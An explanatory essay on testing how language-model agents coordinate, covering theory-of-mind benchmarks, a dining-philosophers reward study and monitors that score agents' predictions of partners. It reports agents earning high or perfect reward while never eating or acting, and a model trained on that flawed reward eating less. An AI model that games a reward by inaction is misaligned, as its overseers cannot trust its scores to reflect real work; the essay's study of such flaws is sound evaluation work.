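Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. These benchmarks borrow their questions from tests for people. Testers can usually assume that a person who predicts someone's behaviour will use the prediction. Language models often don't use theirs, so a high score is weak evidence of how they will treat a partner.

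In the researchers' best example, the partner makes the same move in all 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors. LLaMA-2 70B predicted such partners' moves correctly 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.97 per round, about the same as random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Llama 3 70B did better, but its regret was still 0.24 even when the researchers told it the partner's next move. That was about three times the regret of the simple learning program, which had to work out the move itself.

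These models are old, and the DeepSeek model already did well with fixed partners even though it predicted their moves correctly only 64% of the time. This supports the claim that prediction and action are separate skills.

One objection is that playing all three moves equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent. That is true for a few rounds, but an opponent that has made the same move fifty times is no longer unknown. Another objection, which Riemer and colleagues accept for some uses, is that a system that only advises a person needs only accurate predictions.

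Belief questions also help locate faults. If A enters the corridor at the wrong moment but correctly reports that B is inside, the designer should work on how A makes decisions. If A reports that the corridor is empty, the problem is in its observation. Calling these benchmarks "broken" is therefore fair if someone uses them to show that an agent will respond to its partner, but too strong if someone uses them to diagnose faults.

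### A high reward with no meals

A measure of behaviour can mislead as well. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, published in June, scored language models on the dining philosophers puzzle with a single reward:

$$r = r_{\text{no deadlock}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{meals}} - 0.3\,r_{\text{unfairness}} - 0.1\,r_{\text{idling}}$$

The first term is 1 if the game ends without deadlock. The second is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, the third is the variance in meals between philosophers, and the fourth is the share of actions spent only thinking. The main results below are for five philosophers and five rounds.

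| Model | Mean reward | Deadlock | Meals per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 |

Mistral came third without eating anything. It scored 0.833 for avoiding deadlock in 83.3% of games and lost 0.006 for idling. Because it had no meals, it received no penalty for unequal meals. For the other four models, that penalty was larger than the bonus for eating. Claude, for example, gained 0.053 for its meals and lost 0.063 for their unequal distribution.

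In a smaller experiment, the software couldn't read any of the commands from a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, so the model's agents did nothing and still received a perfect score of 1.0. A tester can catch this kind of error by first scoring an agent that never acts. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest awarding the bonus for avoiding deadlock only when an agent eats, though they didn't test this.

A faulty reward can do more damage in training than in testing. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on this faulty reward, and afterwards the model ate less and deadlocked slightly more often. They did only one short training run, and the difference in reward was not statistically clear, so the result doesn't show that the faulty reward caused these changes.

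### Bets on the partner's next action

Reid and colleagues describe a way to directly test an agent's model of its partners. Before each action, every agent writes down what it expects each of the others to do, and a separate monitor compares these predictions with what happens. In their example, an inventory agent wrongly expects the pricing agent to cut prices to increase demand. Repeated errors of this kind, across many simulated demand surges and supply delays, would reveal a faulty model before the company deploys the agents.

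The bets are more informative if agents attach probabilities to them. If A gives a probability $p$ that B will wait, the monitor can score the bet as $(p-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if B waits and 0 if it enters. Lower scores are better. A bet of 0.8 scores 0.04 if B waits and 0.64 if it enters.

The monitor also needs a baseline. If B waits 90% of the time, a program that always bets 0.9 that B will wait will average a squared error of 0.09 without observing anything, so A's error has to be lower than that. The monitor should count only bets on B's next action, not on what B is already doing.

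A can bet accurately without using the bet to choose its action, as the rock, paper, scissors games show. So the tester should also record how often A's action is the best reply to its own bet. Making bets may also change how A acts, so the tester can collect them from a copy of A that sees the same information but doesn't act.

### Revising a strategy within a session

Even an agent with a good partner model will sometimes choose a strategy that fails, and the tester needs to know whether it then changes its strategy. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) calls this ability adaptive interaction and proposes criteria for it. The agent must revise its strategy in response to feedback during the session. Repeating a fixed policy doesn't count, and neither does learning only between sessions.

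Suggested signs that an agent responds to the other's state are improvement over the session, a change of strategy after a failure, and different responses to different kinds of feedback. To test for the last of these, the tester plants three types of error in the agent's tool results: badly formed output, a request for something the tool can't do, and output that is well formed but wrong. An agent fails the test if it just repeats the same request every time.

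The same test works with messages from a partner. If B's message arrives garbled, A should ask B to send it again. If B replies that it can't reverse, A should stop asking and back out itself. If B claims to be outside the corridor while A's camera shows it inside, A should trust the camera and treat B's later messages with more caution.

Upreti and colleagues have not yet run these tests on any agents. Evaluators also need to measure results alongside their criteria, because two robots in a livelock revise their plans at every step without making progress.
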